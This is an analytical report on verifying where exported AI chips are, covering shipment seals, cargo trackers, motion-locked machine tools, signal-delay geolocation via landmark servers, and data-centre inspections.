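A serial number reveals little after that point. Gigabyte, for example, could trace the Shanghai rack only as far as its Malaysian customer. If a registry had recorded only Gigabyte's sale, investigators would have learned the customer's name sooner, but not what the customer did next.

A seller can extend the record through later resales by contractually requiring each reseller to name the final customer and to impose the same duty on the next reseller, much as one American computer company did in the 1990s. The seller could refuse further orders from a reseller that failed to comply. This gives a regular trader a reason to cooperate, but it has little effect on a shell company set up for one large purchase.

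The registry can also make up for the missing entries by using replies from the chips themselves. Suppose BIS authorises 1,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia and sets a date by which each must send a signed reply from there. If all 1,000 reply on time and pass the location checks, BIS can do without a full record of the resellers in between. If only 900 reply, it can ask the last registered buyer about the 100 specific chips that didn't. The deadline would have to allow time, perhaps several months, for slow construction and for chips held in warehouses.

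## Sealing and tracking shipments in transit

A boxed chip has no power, so it cannot send a signed reply, and it may stay boxed for months. Avellar and Grunewald note that checking location by signal reveals little during shipping and warehousing. Tao Burga says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that once a chip has left port there is "really no way to locate it".

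Smugglers take advantage of the time chips spend in transit. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers containing AI chips, worth more than $12 million, in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, and their paperwork described them as ordinary electronic goods. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, officers suspect the same group of sending 72 servers, worth about $13 million, that they found at the airport in June. A deadline for the first signed reply might have shown that such servers were missing, but probably only after they had reached their buyers.

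To monitor the journey itself, shippers have to attach a device that works while the chips are switched off.

### Bolt seals

A bolt seal is a steel pin with a numbered locking cap. The shipper pushes the pin through the latch on a container's doors and snaps the cap on. It usually costs a few dollars at most, needs no power and records nothing.

ISO 17712, the international standard for these seals, sorts them into three classes: indicative, security and high security. A person can break an indicative seal by hand or with simple snips, while a high-security seal generally takes good bolt cutters or cable cutters, according to an early edition of the standard, ISO (2003). Laboratories determine a seal's class by pulling, shearing, bending and striking it, as the contents of BSI's *BS ISO 17712:2010* (2010) show. C-TPAT, a US customs programme for companies that secure their own supply chains,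 requires the high-security class, according to *What Is ISO 17712?* by the seal maker Mega Fortris.

A seal's class measures its strength, but a smuggler can cut even a strong bolt, open the container and fit a copy with the same number. The standard therefore has separate tests for whether tampering leaves evidence. Passing them doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to defeat the seal by a method the laboratory did not try.

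Seals also reveal tampering only if someone inspects them. The 2003 edition states that even high-security seals require inspection, and ISO (2010) warns that seals work only if their users select, store, record, apply and check them properly, tasks the standard does not cover. An inspector should compare the seal's number with one that the sender transmitted separately, because a smuggler can forge the papers that travel with the goods. If inspectors notice the interference in 80 per cent of the resealed containers they examine, they will catch 80 per cent of the openings by examining every container, but only 8 per cent by examining one in ten.

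According to the current edition, ISO (2013), a seal is meant to show whether anyone has entered the container through its doors. It will not reveal a hole in the container wall. A pallet of servers sent by air may have no container doors to seal, so the shipper has to run a cable or fibre around each crate instead.

### Seals that record when someone opens them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Since the 1960s, its ordinary seal has been a copper and brass cap that closes a loop of wire. This seal is passive, so the IAEA learns nothing from it until an inspector returns. Inspectors can check a newer passive seal, no larger than a coin, on the spot with a handheld device.

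The IAEA's COBRA seal uses a cable of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and the inspector shines a light through the cable and photographs the pattern. At the next visit, the inspector photographs it again and compares the two images. A smuggler who replaced the seal would have to reproduce the pattern as well as the seal's number. The IAEA installs about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually together with metal seals.

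An electronic seal also records when someone opens it. In the IAEA's electronic optical sealing system, a small unit sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop at short intervals. If someone opens the loop, the pulse does not come back, and the unit logs the date, time and duration of the opening. The entry remains after the loop is closed again, and inspectors can query the unit remotely.

Knowing when a crate of servers was opened would often identify the company that had custody of it. If the log records that a crate was open for 40 minutes on a Tuesday night, investigators can ask which warehouse held it then. A bolt seal would show only that someone had opened the crate between the factory and the destination.

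The electronic unit needs most of the same protections as a meter, and its fibre protects only what it encloses. The unit cannot determine its location, which is a serious limitation for freight, though a minor one for nuclear storage.

### East Africa's cargo trackers

Cargo trackers add location reporting to electronic seals. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda launched the Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking System (RECTS) in 2017, partly to stop traders dumping untaxed transit goods. The British government financed the system, which cost $4.4 million according to allAfrica's *East Africa*.

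The EastAfrican's *Kenya joins Uganda, Rwanda in e-cargo tracking system* (2017) describes a magnetic device that customs attaches to the back of a container and arms before the truck leaves port. Kenya's current specification, the Kenya Revenue Authority's *Multi-Vendor-User Owned Eseals Framework*, requires it to work as follows:

- The device finds its position by satellite and reports it over the mobile network every five minutes.
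- It sends an alarm within two seconds if someone interferes with its cable, detaches it or opens the container.
- It also sends an alarm if the truck leaves its route, stops for too long or has an accident, or if someone without authority tries to arm or disarm the device.
- Where there is no mobile signal, it stores events and sends them later.
- Its battery lasts at least 60 days.

Staff in national control rooms see the alarms and send response teams, which wait along the stretches of road where diversion is most common.

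The charge to transporters has changed several times:

| Scheme | Charge to the transporter |
|---|---|
| Earlier private trackers, bought | About $1,200 to install, plus $100 a month |
| Earlier private trackers, leased | About $2,500 a year, or $52 a trip |
| RECTS from 2017 | Free, except for lost seals |
| RECTS from 26 October 2026 | $350–500 for each seal, plus about $30 a month |

The EastAfrican gives the purchase price of the earlier trackers. TradeMark Africa's *RECTS Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the lease price and describes the free service. UA.News' *Kenyan transporters demand answers over 13,000 seals* gives the newest prices. At four trips a month, a new seal would cost about $15 to $18 a trip in its first year, a third of the old lease price.

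Kenyan transporters object to paying for cargo seals at all. The Standard's *KRA's unveils new system to boost cargo security and risk management* reports that Kenya moved to seals that users buy or rent from 15 approved companies, partly because too few state-owned seals were available when trucks needed them. On 4 November the Kenya Transporters Association told its members to stop loading cargo that required the new seals. Radio Generation's *Transporters suspend loading of cargo over KRA's new customs monitoring costs* reports that the association supports monitoring but wants the cost deducted from its members' taxes.

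### What tracking changed

Customs tracks only the cargo it considers riskiest. *Exploring the impact of the Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking System* (Dongo, Rono and Nuwagaba, 2020) reports that customs tracked 135,046 of 677,521 consignments, or 20 per cent, between 2017 and June 2019. Response teams in Kenya and Uganda handled 2,468 high-risk alerts. Of these, 109 were attempted diversions, with about $2.5 million in tax at stake. Another 884 involved goods moving to a different vehicle, which can be a legitimate response to a breakdown.

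The 109 cases are evidence that the alarms helped officers to intervene, although Dongo works for the Ugandan customs department and the figures come from the system's own reports. The figures do not show how far diversion fell, because the study has no comparable count from before 2017 and omits any diversion that set off no alarm. The Standard's *Real-time electronic tracking system cuts cargo theft, dumping* reported that a Kenyan official claimed 99.9 per cent of tracked cargo moves safely. But the 109 cases make up less than 0.1 per cent of the tracked consignments, so the share of consignments not diverted would have been 99.9 per cent even if officers had stopped none of those attempts.

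Estimates of the time saved vary enormously:

| Source | Route from Mombasa | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michira | Malaba, on the Ugandan border | About 73 hours | 66 hours |
| Dongo and colleagues | Malaba | 6 days | 3 days |
| Dongo and colleagues | Kampala | 14 days | 3 or 4 days |
| Lewis | Kampala | 21 days | 4–5 days |

The smallest estimate, in *Tracking tool cuts cargo transit time* (Michira, 2017), is the most believable because it compares monthly averages for the same road between March and November 2017. The largest comes from a TradeMark Africa report cited in *High praise for UK funded tracking system in East Africa* (Lewis, 2024). When RECTS started, a freight association put the journey to Kampala at 4.8 days, so the baselines of 14 and 21 days, if correct, must date from earlier years, before other customs reforms.

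Average transit time also fell for untracked cargo, from 4.5 days in 2014 to 3.1 in 2018, while that of tracked cargo fell from 1.9 to 1.6, according to *Countries in East Africa cut transit time* (Balamaga, 2019). Balamaga, who managed the project in Uganda, estimates that tracking saves $311 a consignment, based on 2.07 days at $150 a day for delay charges and a customs escort. Honest chip importers might accept trackers more readily if customs cleared their crates faster in return.

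### Keeping the tracking company honest

Private companies ran Kenya's earlier trackers. *The Effect of Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking Systems on Cargo Safety* (Wakuka, 2024) reports that the trackers' authorised routes could be altered and that the devices failed to send alerts about tampering and diversion. Tracking companies also allegedly took part in the 2019 scheme in which smugglers switched off trackers before reaching the border.

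The East African Community's current rules, the *Administrative Guidelines for EAC RECTS Integration*, let private suppliers provide the seals but not control the readings. Each seal reports directly to the regional server, and suppliers may not run a separate monitoring system. Only a customs officer with a staff card may arm or disarm a seal, and a camera must record the process. A supplier must provide a bond in advance and is liable for the lost tax if its seal fails or it colludes with a smuggler.

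A corrupt customs officer could still disarm a seal, but the system would record whose card was used. The bond also gives the supplier a reason to report its own failures early. These rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

### Trackers hidden in AI server shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI chips. They tracked only selected shipments already under investigation, to build cases against smugglers, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Five people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging. The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, which carried the Reuters story, adds that the five did not know who had installed them or where along the route.

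Red Hot Cyber, citing the same report, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone. One source had seen pictures and videos of chip resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

All of this comes from unnamed sources in one news report, and Reuters could not establish how often the authorities use trackers. If the account of resellers is right, some smugglers already search for them. Placing several trackers in a shipment helps, because a smuggler who finds the one on the box may stop looking before finding the others.

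Hiding trackers in a small share of crates could also help protect the rest. If the authorities hid trackers in 2 per cent of all crates, chosen at random, a smuggler who diverted 50 crates would have a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one tracker (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64). Searching every crate would lower that chance, but it takes time and breaks the seals.

### Machine tools that lock after a move

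Advanced machine tools can make parts for nuclear weapons, and their manufacturers cannot control who buys them second-hand. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that the Japanese company Citizen began fitting motion detectors to machines for Asian customers in 2001 and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Citizen's competitor Mazak later did the same.

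When someone moves the machine, the detector trips and the machine will not restart. The owner has to ask the manufacturer for a unique code, as American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* explains. The patent *Start limiting device and machine tool* describes a lock that blocks the start command until someone enters the right password. The detector needs its own power because it has to work while the machine is unplugged. Some designs measure how far the machine has turned, since it is hard to load one onto a truck without rotating it.

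American Machinist concluded that these machines could not be moved to Pyongyang or Tehran and used there. That is true only if nobody can defeat the lock and the manufacturer refuses to issue the code. The detector shows that a machine has moved but not where, so an owner could take it abroad and claim to have rearranged the factory. The manufacturer needs independent evidence of the new location before issuing the code.

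The same approach could close the transit gap for AI chips. A server could leave the factory locked, and the designer could unlock it once there was proof that it was at the authorised site. A smuggler could still steal the crate but could not use the chips without breaking the lock. Burga, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, objects that whoever can disable chips remotely might misuse that power, and that an outsider might gain access to it.

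Honest operators would also trip the detector whenever they moved a working board to another rack. In the same article, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a less disruptive version in which neighbouring systems continually check that the others are still there. Someone who wanted to move one server undetected would have to move the whole group. This method only works while the servers are running, so it cannot protect them in a crate.

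The cost of building a detector into an AI server is unknown. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon estimated in 2020 that adding location tracking, with programming in secure rooms, would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra $3 would be trivial for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but an AI server would need different hardware, so the estimate may not apply.

### Protecting a pallet of AI servers

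Servers are worth much more than most East African cargo. The tracked consignments there carried an average of about $12,700 in unpaid tax, while one server in the alleged Earthmade order cost about $280,000. A $500 electronic seal would add less than 0.2 per cent to the price of a single server, even if the shipper used it only once. But smugglers could afford to spend much more on defeating the seal.

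A shipper could combine the devices in this order:

1. Before packing, the server builder switches on each server, obtains a signed reply from every chip and records the serial numbers. This gives the verifier a last confirmed reading.
2. An independent witness watches the packing. The builder runs a fibre loop around each crate so that neither the lid nor the base can come off without opening it. A seal on the pallet's outer wrapping alone would fail as soon as a warehouse split the pallet.
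3. The builder connects a tracker to the loop and fastens a second one inside the server's case. The metal case and crowded warehouses can block radio signals, so the verifier should test the inner tracker before departure.
4. During a flight, the trackers turn off their radios but continue to record. The verifier should expect silence between two airports and investigate it anywhere else.

A crate may stay in storage longer than its tracker's battery lasts. Reporting every five minutes for 60 days takes 17,280 reports. At one report an hour, the same number would cover almost two years, although the battery would also lose charge between reports. The tracker could report hourly while the crate is still and every five minutes while it moves.

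Seals are harder to manage when a shipment is lawfully opened than while it is moving. A customs officer may inspect the crate, and a company that assembles racks has to take the servers out. Each time, an authorized person should disarm the seal, record who is present, compare the serial numbers with the packing list, and reseal whatever leaves. The assembler would ship racks instead of crates, so the record must link each server to its new rack.

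The Super Micro case shows why protection cannot stop at delivery. The servers allegedly reached the company that had ordered them before going on to China, so an intact seal would have confirmed each delivery. A tracker inside the server could have followed it to China if nobody had removed the tracker.

The verifier should therefore keep the inner tracker active until the chips are installed and have sent their first signed reply from the site. After that, checks on running chips can take over. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, for example, reports the locations of installed chips to participating companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The time between unpacking and the first reply should be short, because a server can be moved from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong in less than a day.

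| | Seal on the box | Tracker in the server | Detector on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Whether someone opened the box | Where the tracker is | Whether the board has moved |
| In transit | Works, but a passive seal needs an inspector | Works if its signal gets out | Works if it has a battery |
| After unpacking | Stops protecting the chips | Works until its battery fails or someone removes it | Keeps working |
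| Easiest way around it | Wait for delivery, then open the box | Remove it or block its signal | Deceive whoever issues the unlock code |
| Current use | Routine for freight | US investigations | Machine tools |

A seal and a tracker are the practical choice for now, because both exist and neither requires changes to the chip. Together, they can reveal smuggling whether the smuggler opens the loop and leaves the tracker behind or takes the sealed crate elsewhere with the tracker inside. The detector would protect chips the longest, but designers would have to build it into new boards, so it would not help with chips already sold.

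### Who receives the readings

The reseller should not receive the readings first or be able to change them. As in East Africa, the devices could report directly to a server that neither the buyer nor the seller controls. BIS or an independent auditor could run it. The exporter and buyer could see the readings from their own shipments, which would help them deal with ordinary theft and delays. As with the chip registry, competitors should not have access to the readings.

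BIS cannot send a response team to a warehouse in Malaysia, so an alarm should go to the local customs service at the same time, under an agreement that lets its officers hold the goods. Malaysian customs has shown it can seize servers in transit, but a crate may leave the airport within hours. The agreement has to settle in advance which alarms justify stopping a shipment, because a flat battery and a signal blocked by a smuggler can look the same on a screen.

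## Checking where installed chips are by signal delay

Delay-based location verification can take over from seals and trackers once the data centre has switched the chips on. A verifier times the signed replies that a chip sends over a network. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close by. Avellar and Grunewald count this method among those that could be in use within about a year, and they consider it less invasive than an inspection.

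### Satellite positions and internet addresses

A satellite receiver can find its position to within a few metres, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. Ordinary receivers also accept fake signals. IAPS cites researchers who faked satellite signals for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Galileo's authentication service, which the smart tachograph uses, makes signals harder to fake but does not prevent replays of genuine ones.

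An internet address is also weak evidence of where a chip is. Databases list where each block of addresses is supposedly in use, but a company can appear to be in another country by sending its traffic through a server there, as a VPN does. IAPS thinks satellite positions and internet addresses are probably good enough for checking companies that are very worried about being caught, but not those with a strong reason to cheat.

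### From a challenge to a distance

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place that times a chip's replies. Combining IAPS's 2024 paper with its IAPS implementation plan gives the following procedure:

1. **Place the landmarks.** The verifier can rent servers in existing data centres, preferably ones connected directly to the chip owner's internet provider. IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would cover the world. Regions far from China and Russia need only a few each, while East Asia needs about one per major city.
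2. **Calibrate them.** The landmarks time signals to one another over known distances, which shows how delay relates to distance in that region. They repeat this regularly because networks change.
3. **Open a path.** Data-centre firewalls normally block such signals from outside, so the operator has to let them through.
4. **Send a fresh challenge.** The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts its clock.
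5. **Receive the signed reply.** The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature. It does not need to trust any clock in the data centre.
6. **Keep the shortest time.** Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the landmark makes about 20 attempts and uses the fastest.
7. **Compute the limit.** The verifier converts the shortest time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
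8. **Combine the landmarks.** The chip must be within the limit from every landmark, which narrows the area.
9. **Repeat on other days.** The verifier flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days.

The limit in step 7 comes from this formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round trip − minimum processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling the distance twice. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be up to about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to about 150 km. The 150 km figure is the safer bound because it also holds for radio and laser links.

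The processing time that the verifier subtracts must be the shortest in which any machine could produce the reply, not the time the chip usually takes. If the verifier subtracts 5 ms for signing and a cheat can sign in 1 ms, the other 4 ms can hide an extra 400 km of fibre between the verifier and the chip. Subtracting nothing, as in the examples below, is the cautious choice, although it makes the distance limit looser when signing is slow.

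Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server handles the network connection and passes messages to and from the AI chip. If that processor could sign for the chip, the landmark would locate the processor instead. IAPS therefore wants the processor only to relay messages that the AI chip has signed. Newer products that put the two processors close together also make them harder to separate.

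### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 3 ms. The chip is within 300 km, or 450 km on the safer bound. Leaving aside disputed reefs in the South China Sea, the nearest Chinese territory is the island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China. Slower replies rule out less:

| Shortest round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
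|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

Signals often take detours or wait in queues, so a reply in 25 ms does not show that the chip is in China. In an extreme example from IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, and the verifier should try a closer landmark before suspecting the operator.

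Even the 3 ms reply cannot always show which country a chip is in. Singapore, the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru and the Indonesian island of Batam are all within a few dozen kilometres of one another. A chip authorised for Johor Bahru could be re-exported to Batam and still pass the check.

The result can depend on the assumed signal speed. In one of IAPS's examples, the round trip between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 9.33 ms, which is double the one-way delay IAPS gives. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, so IAPS concludes that it is not in China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, which is the safer assumption, the limit is about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. A landmark in Tokyo would be close enough to the chip for the delay to rule out China.

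IAPS ran trials with real network timings and found that the safer bound might fail to clear compliant chips more than half the time. The remedy is again to put landmarks closer to the chips.

### Sites close to a border

Signal delay from a landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the chip is closer to the landmark than that territory is. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. Both cities are about 280 km from Warsaw, so signal delay from a landmark in Warsaw could not distinguish them even with perfectly straight cables.

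A landmark in Gdansk could rule out that the chips are in the city of Kaliningrad. With 20 km of cable to the chips, the signal's round trip takes 0.2 ms. If network equipment adds 0.3 ms, the total of 0.5 ms puts the chips within 50 km, assuming the signal travels at its usual speed in fiber, or within 75 km on the safer assumption that it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Kaliningrad is outside both limits. One more millisecond of equipment delay would raise them to 150 and 225 km and make the result inconclusive. A site near a border therefore needs a landmark in the same city with a very direct connection, and preferably a second one in case the first fails.

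IAPS says coverage needs to be especially dense in the areas facing China across the Taiwan Strait and along the border between the two Koreas. For sites where landmarks are not precise enough, it suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

### Narrowing the area with several landmarks

Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Penang, about 590 km apart, each receive a chip's reply 4 ms after sending it a signal. If the signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 400 km of both landmarks. Circles of that radius around the landmarks overlap in a lens about 210 km wide and 540 km long, which contains Kuala Lumpur and a strip of Sumatra but not Singapore. If the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius grows to 600 km and the overlap includes Singapore.

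More precise methods estimate the chip's most likely position instead of excluding impossible ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe one that uses past measurements to draw a probability map around each landmark and finds the point that best fits all the maps. According to IAPS, researchers in Europe achieved a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks, and others reached similar precision in the United States with 450. With excellent coverage, one recent method achieved a median error below 10 km.

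These estimates depend on how networks normally behave, whereas the vacuum limit depends only on physics. IAPS's calibration method, for example, draws a curve that about 95 per cent of the measurements fall below, so about one in 20 was of a machine farther away than the curve allows, even though nobody was cheating. Estimates are useful for finding chips that may have moved, but the vacuum limit is better evidence that a chip is not in China.

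Changes in delay over time can also help show whether chips have moved. If 1,000 chips usually reply in about 3 ms and suddenly all take 5 ms, the internet provider has probably changed the route. If only 100 slow down, they may have moved to another building, and the verifier can ask the operator about them by serial number.

### Tests on real chips

A prototype delay check already exists for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary but successful and give no accuracy figure. It shows that delay checks can work with a widely used chip, but not how well they would work across a continent or against someone trying to cheat.

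*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a location check on a rented server with Nvidia's B200, a newer chip from the Blackwell generation. The check used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted mostly by volunteers. It placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The method needed neither special access to the server nor a key from Nvidia.

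That precision would be more than enough to tell Malaysia from China. But the measurement covered only one server, and its operator was not trying to hide it. A method that works without Nvidia's key is convenient for a customer who wants to check a cloud provider, but an export verifier also needs the signed reply, which ties the measurement to a particular chip in the registry.

### How Fleet Intelligence locates chips

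Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software that customers install on their servers. Before its release, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, and the company was exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

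Nvidia has disclosed little about precision. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, compares the tool to other internet-based location services, and PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says its accuracy is similar to that of looking up an internet address. Wccftech describes the result as the country where the chip is operating. None of these reports gives an error in kilometres, so they don't show how the tool would perform near a border.

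Nvidia explained the identity check more fully in a technical post in May 2026, when the software became generally available. Nvidia's attestation service checks each chip's signed evidence of its configuration daily, or whenever the customer requests it.

The post says that customers can view their chips by "compute zone", meaning a group of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but it does not mention delay measurements. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes inventory reports that customers can filter by zone. If the zone is just what the customer entered at enrolment, it is the operator's own declaration, and a verifier would need the delay measurements to test it.

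The software supports Hopper chips but provides attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. On Hopper chips, it therefore lacks the signed reply that a secure delay check needs. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit comes from the software, not the chip. The limit matters because Hopper chips account for much of the known diversion.

In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which it said covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. For comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000. The software is supposed to verify chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, but Nvidia did not say how it would establish those locations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet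 Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. For now, outsiders can therefore assess only the identity check.

### Weaknesses and countermeasures

An operator who wants to hide a diverted chip can attack the identity check, the timing or the landmarks:

| Weakness | What it does to the check | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A decoy at the authorised site answers for the real chip | Stronger protection for the key, fingerprints, and inspection of a sample of chips |
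| Relayed reply | A server at the authorised site passes the challenge to the real chip elsewhere | A strict time limit, since the relay adds the journey to the chip and back |
| Compromised landmark | The landmark reports false times | Several landmarks under separate control, and calculations that tolerate some false readings |
| Faster network path | The chip seems closer than it would over ordinary connections | The vacuum-speed limit, closer landmarks, and checks of the signal's route |

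Protecting the key deserves the most effort, because a copied key can defeat the check however far away the chip is. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip, where removing it would take highly specialised tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-protected devices that enforce rules on AI chips, argues that better physical protection for the key would make delay checks much more trustworthy than they would be with existing chips.

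*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates delay checks in software as feasible in the near term, but says that versions with strong hardware tamper resistance still need research and development.

The landmarks are ordinary servers, so intruders can break into them. IAPS cites a study in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would be the easiest for Chinese agencies to reach, but the verifier does not need any there, because it only has to confirm that chips are in permitted countries.

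An attacker could also flood the landmarks with traffic so that no chip can reach them. IAPS notes that most such attacks last only hours. They would do little to disrupt a verifier that spreads its landmarks among several companies and repeats missed checks.

### Whether a cheat can only add delay

IAPS's implementation plan says that VPNs, relays and deliberate delays cannot defeat the system, because they usually slow the reply, which widens the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers also argues that a slowed reply could widen this area so much, perhaps to the whole globe, that it would alert the regulator. This argument depends on the key never having left the chip and on the verifier's time limit leaving no slack.

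If someone has copied the chip's key, a decoy in Singapore can reply to the landmark in 1 ms while the real chip is in Beijing. The landmark correctly measures the delay to the decoy, so a stricter time limit would not help.

Allowing for poor networks adds slack to the delay limit. Suppose the round trip between the Singapore landmark and some honest chips in Malaysia takes 25 ms because their provider uses a roundabout route, and the verifier sets its limit at 25 ms so that they pass. A signal over straight fibre needs only about 20 ms to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back, so a chip in Hainan with a sufficiently direct connection could also pass.

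Calibration can create the same slack. If ordinary traffic in the region covers 50 km per millisecond of round trip, a calibrated estimate converts 22 ms into 1,100 km and wrongly excludes Hainan. IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson, who acknowledged that their method works only if no private network much better than the internet links the sites. IAPS found no published calculation of how much time a cheat could save with such a network.

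The verifier can remove the slack by basing the limit on the speed of light instead of typical signal speeds. With a limit of 12 ms from Singapore, a reply from Hainan would arrive too late even if it traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Some chips that are where their owners say they are may also miss the limit and need a closer landmark, so the extra security requires more landmarks.

Added delay can also help a cheat when the verifier estimates a chip's most likely position, because slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others shifts the estimate. In a 2010 study cited by IAPS, this method moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. If the verifier used a fixed time limit instead, added delay would only make the chip fail. The common claim therefore holds for a strict time limit with a secure key and honest landmarks,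 but not for looser versions of the check.

### Isolated data centres

Some data centres have no internet connection, for example because they handle military or confidential work, so an outside landmark can't reach their chips. O’Gara and colleagues mention satellite networks as another channel, but a round trip through a satellite 550 km overhead includes at least 2,200 km of travel up and down. This takes over 7 ms and adds about 1,100 km to the safer bound, unless the verifier can subtract this delay. An operator that isolates its network for security may also refuse any outside link.

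Another option is to put the landmark in the same building as the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the landmark can be a protected device, and that one very close to the chips could locate them very precisely. A round trip of 0.01 ms would put a chip within 1 km at the speed of light in fibre, or within 1.5 km using the safer bound of its speed in a vacuum. Processing time matters far more at this range, because 0.1 ms of unexplained processing adds as much delay as another 10 km of fibre between the landmark and the chip.

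A local landmark proves only that the chips are near it, and an operator could move both together. An inspector would therefore have to install the landmark and seal it in place. The landmark could have a motion detector, like those in machine tools, and erase its keys if someone moved it. It could also store signed results for the inspector to collect on the next visit, so it would not need an outside connection.

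The verifier might also test whether a large group of chips is still together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests setting a computing problem that only many chips in one place could solve in the time allowed. If all the chips at a site passed such a test, an inspector who physically located a few of them would have good evidence of where the rest are. The paper lists this as a possibility for research, not a working method.

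Some operators may accept a connection but object to revealing where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the device on the chip times the signals itself, possibly without identifying itself to the landmark, and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The verifier learns less about the site but, without the timings, must trust the device more. If an operator allows neither a connection nor a local landmark, the verifier has no signal to time, and someone has to inspect the chips in person.

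## Inspecting sites and following up discrepancies

When a chip cannot respond over a network, or stops responding, someone has to inspect it in person or by video, or have the operator send it in. Avellar and Grunewald rate four ways of doing this, based on their judgement rather than on tests. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find the method hard to evade.

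| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |

### Visiting a data centre

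An inspection by BIS or an approved auditor could go as follows:

1. The operator sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery records. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors.
2. On arrival, the inspectors check those people's credentials. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.
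3. The inspectors compare the number of chips with the number in BIS's records. They then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
4. They look for tampering on the labels and test whether the equipment works.
5. They take photographs that record the time and place, and write a report listing each discrepancy and the operator's explanation.

The serial numbers in step 3 should come from the seller's records or the chip registry, not from the operator's own list.

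Because labels can be faked, inspectors should also switch on the sampled chips and confirm their identities by attestation. This check can be stronger in person than over the internet, because an inspector can connect a computer directly to the server and unplug its other network cables, which prevents the server from forwarding the challenge to a chip elsewhere. A decoy would then need a copied key to pass. The check interrupts the server's work, so inspectors would use it only on the sample.

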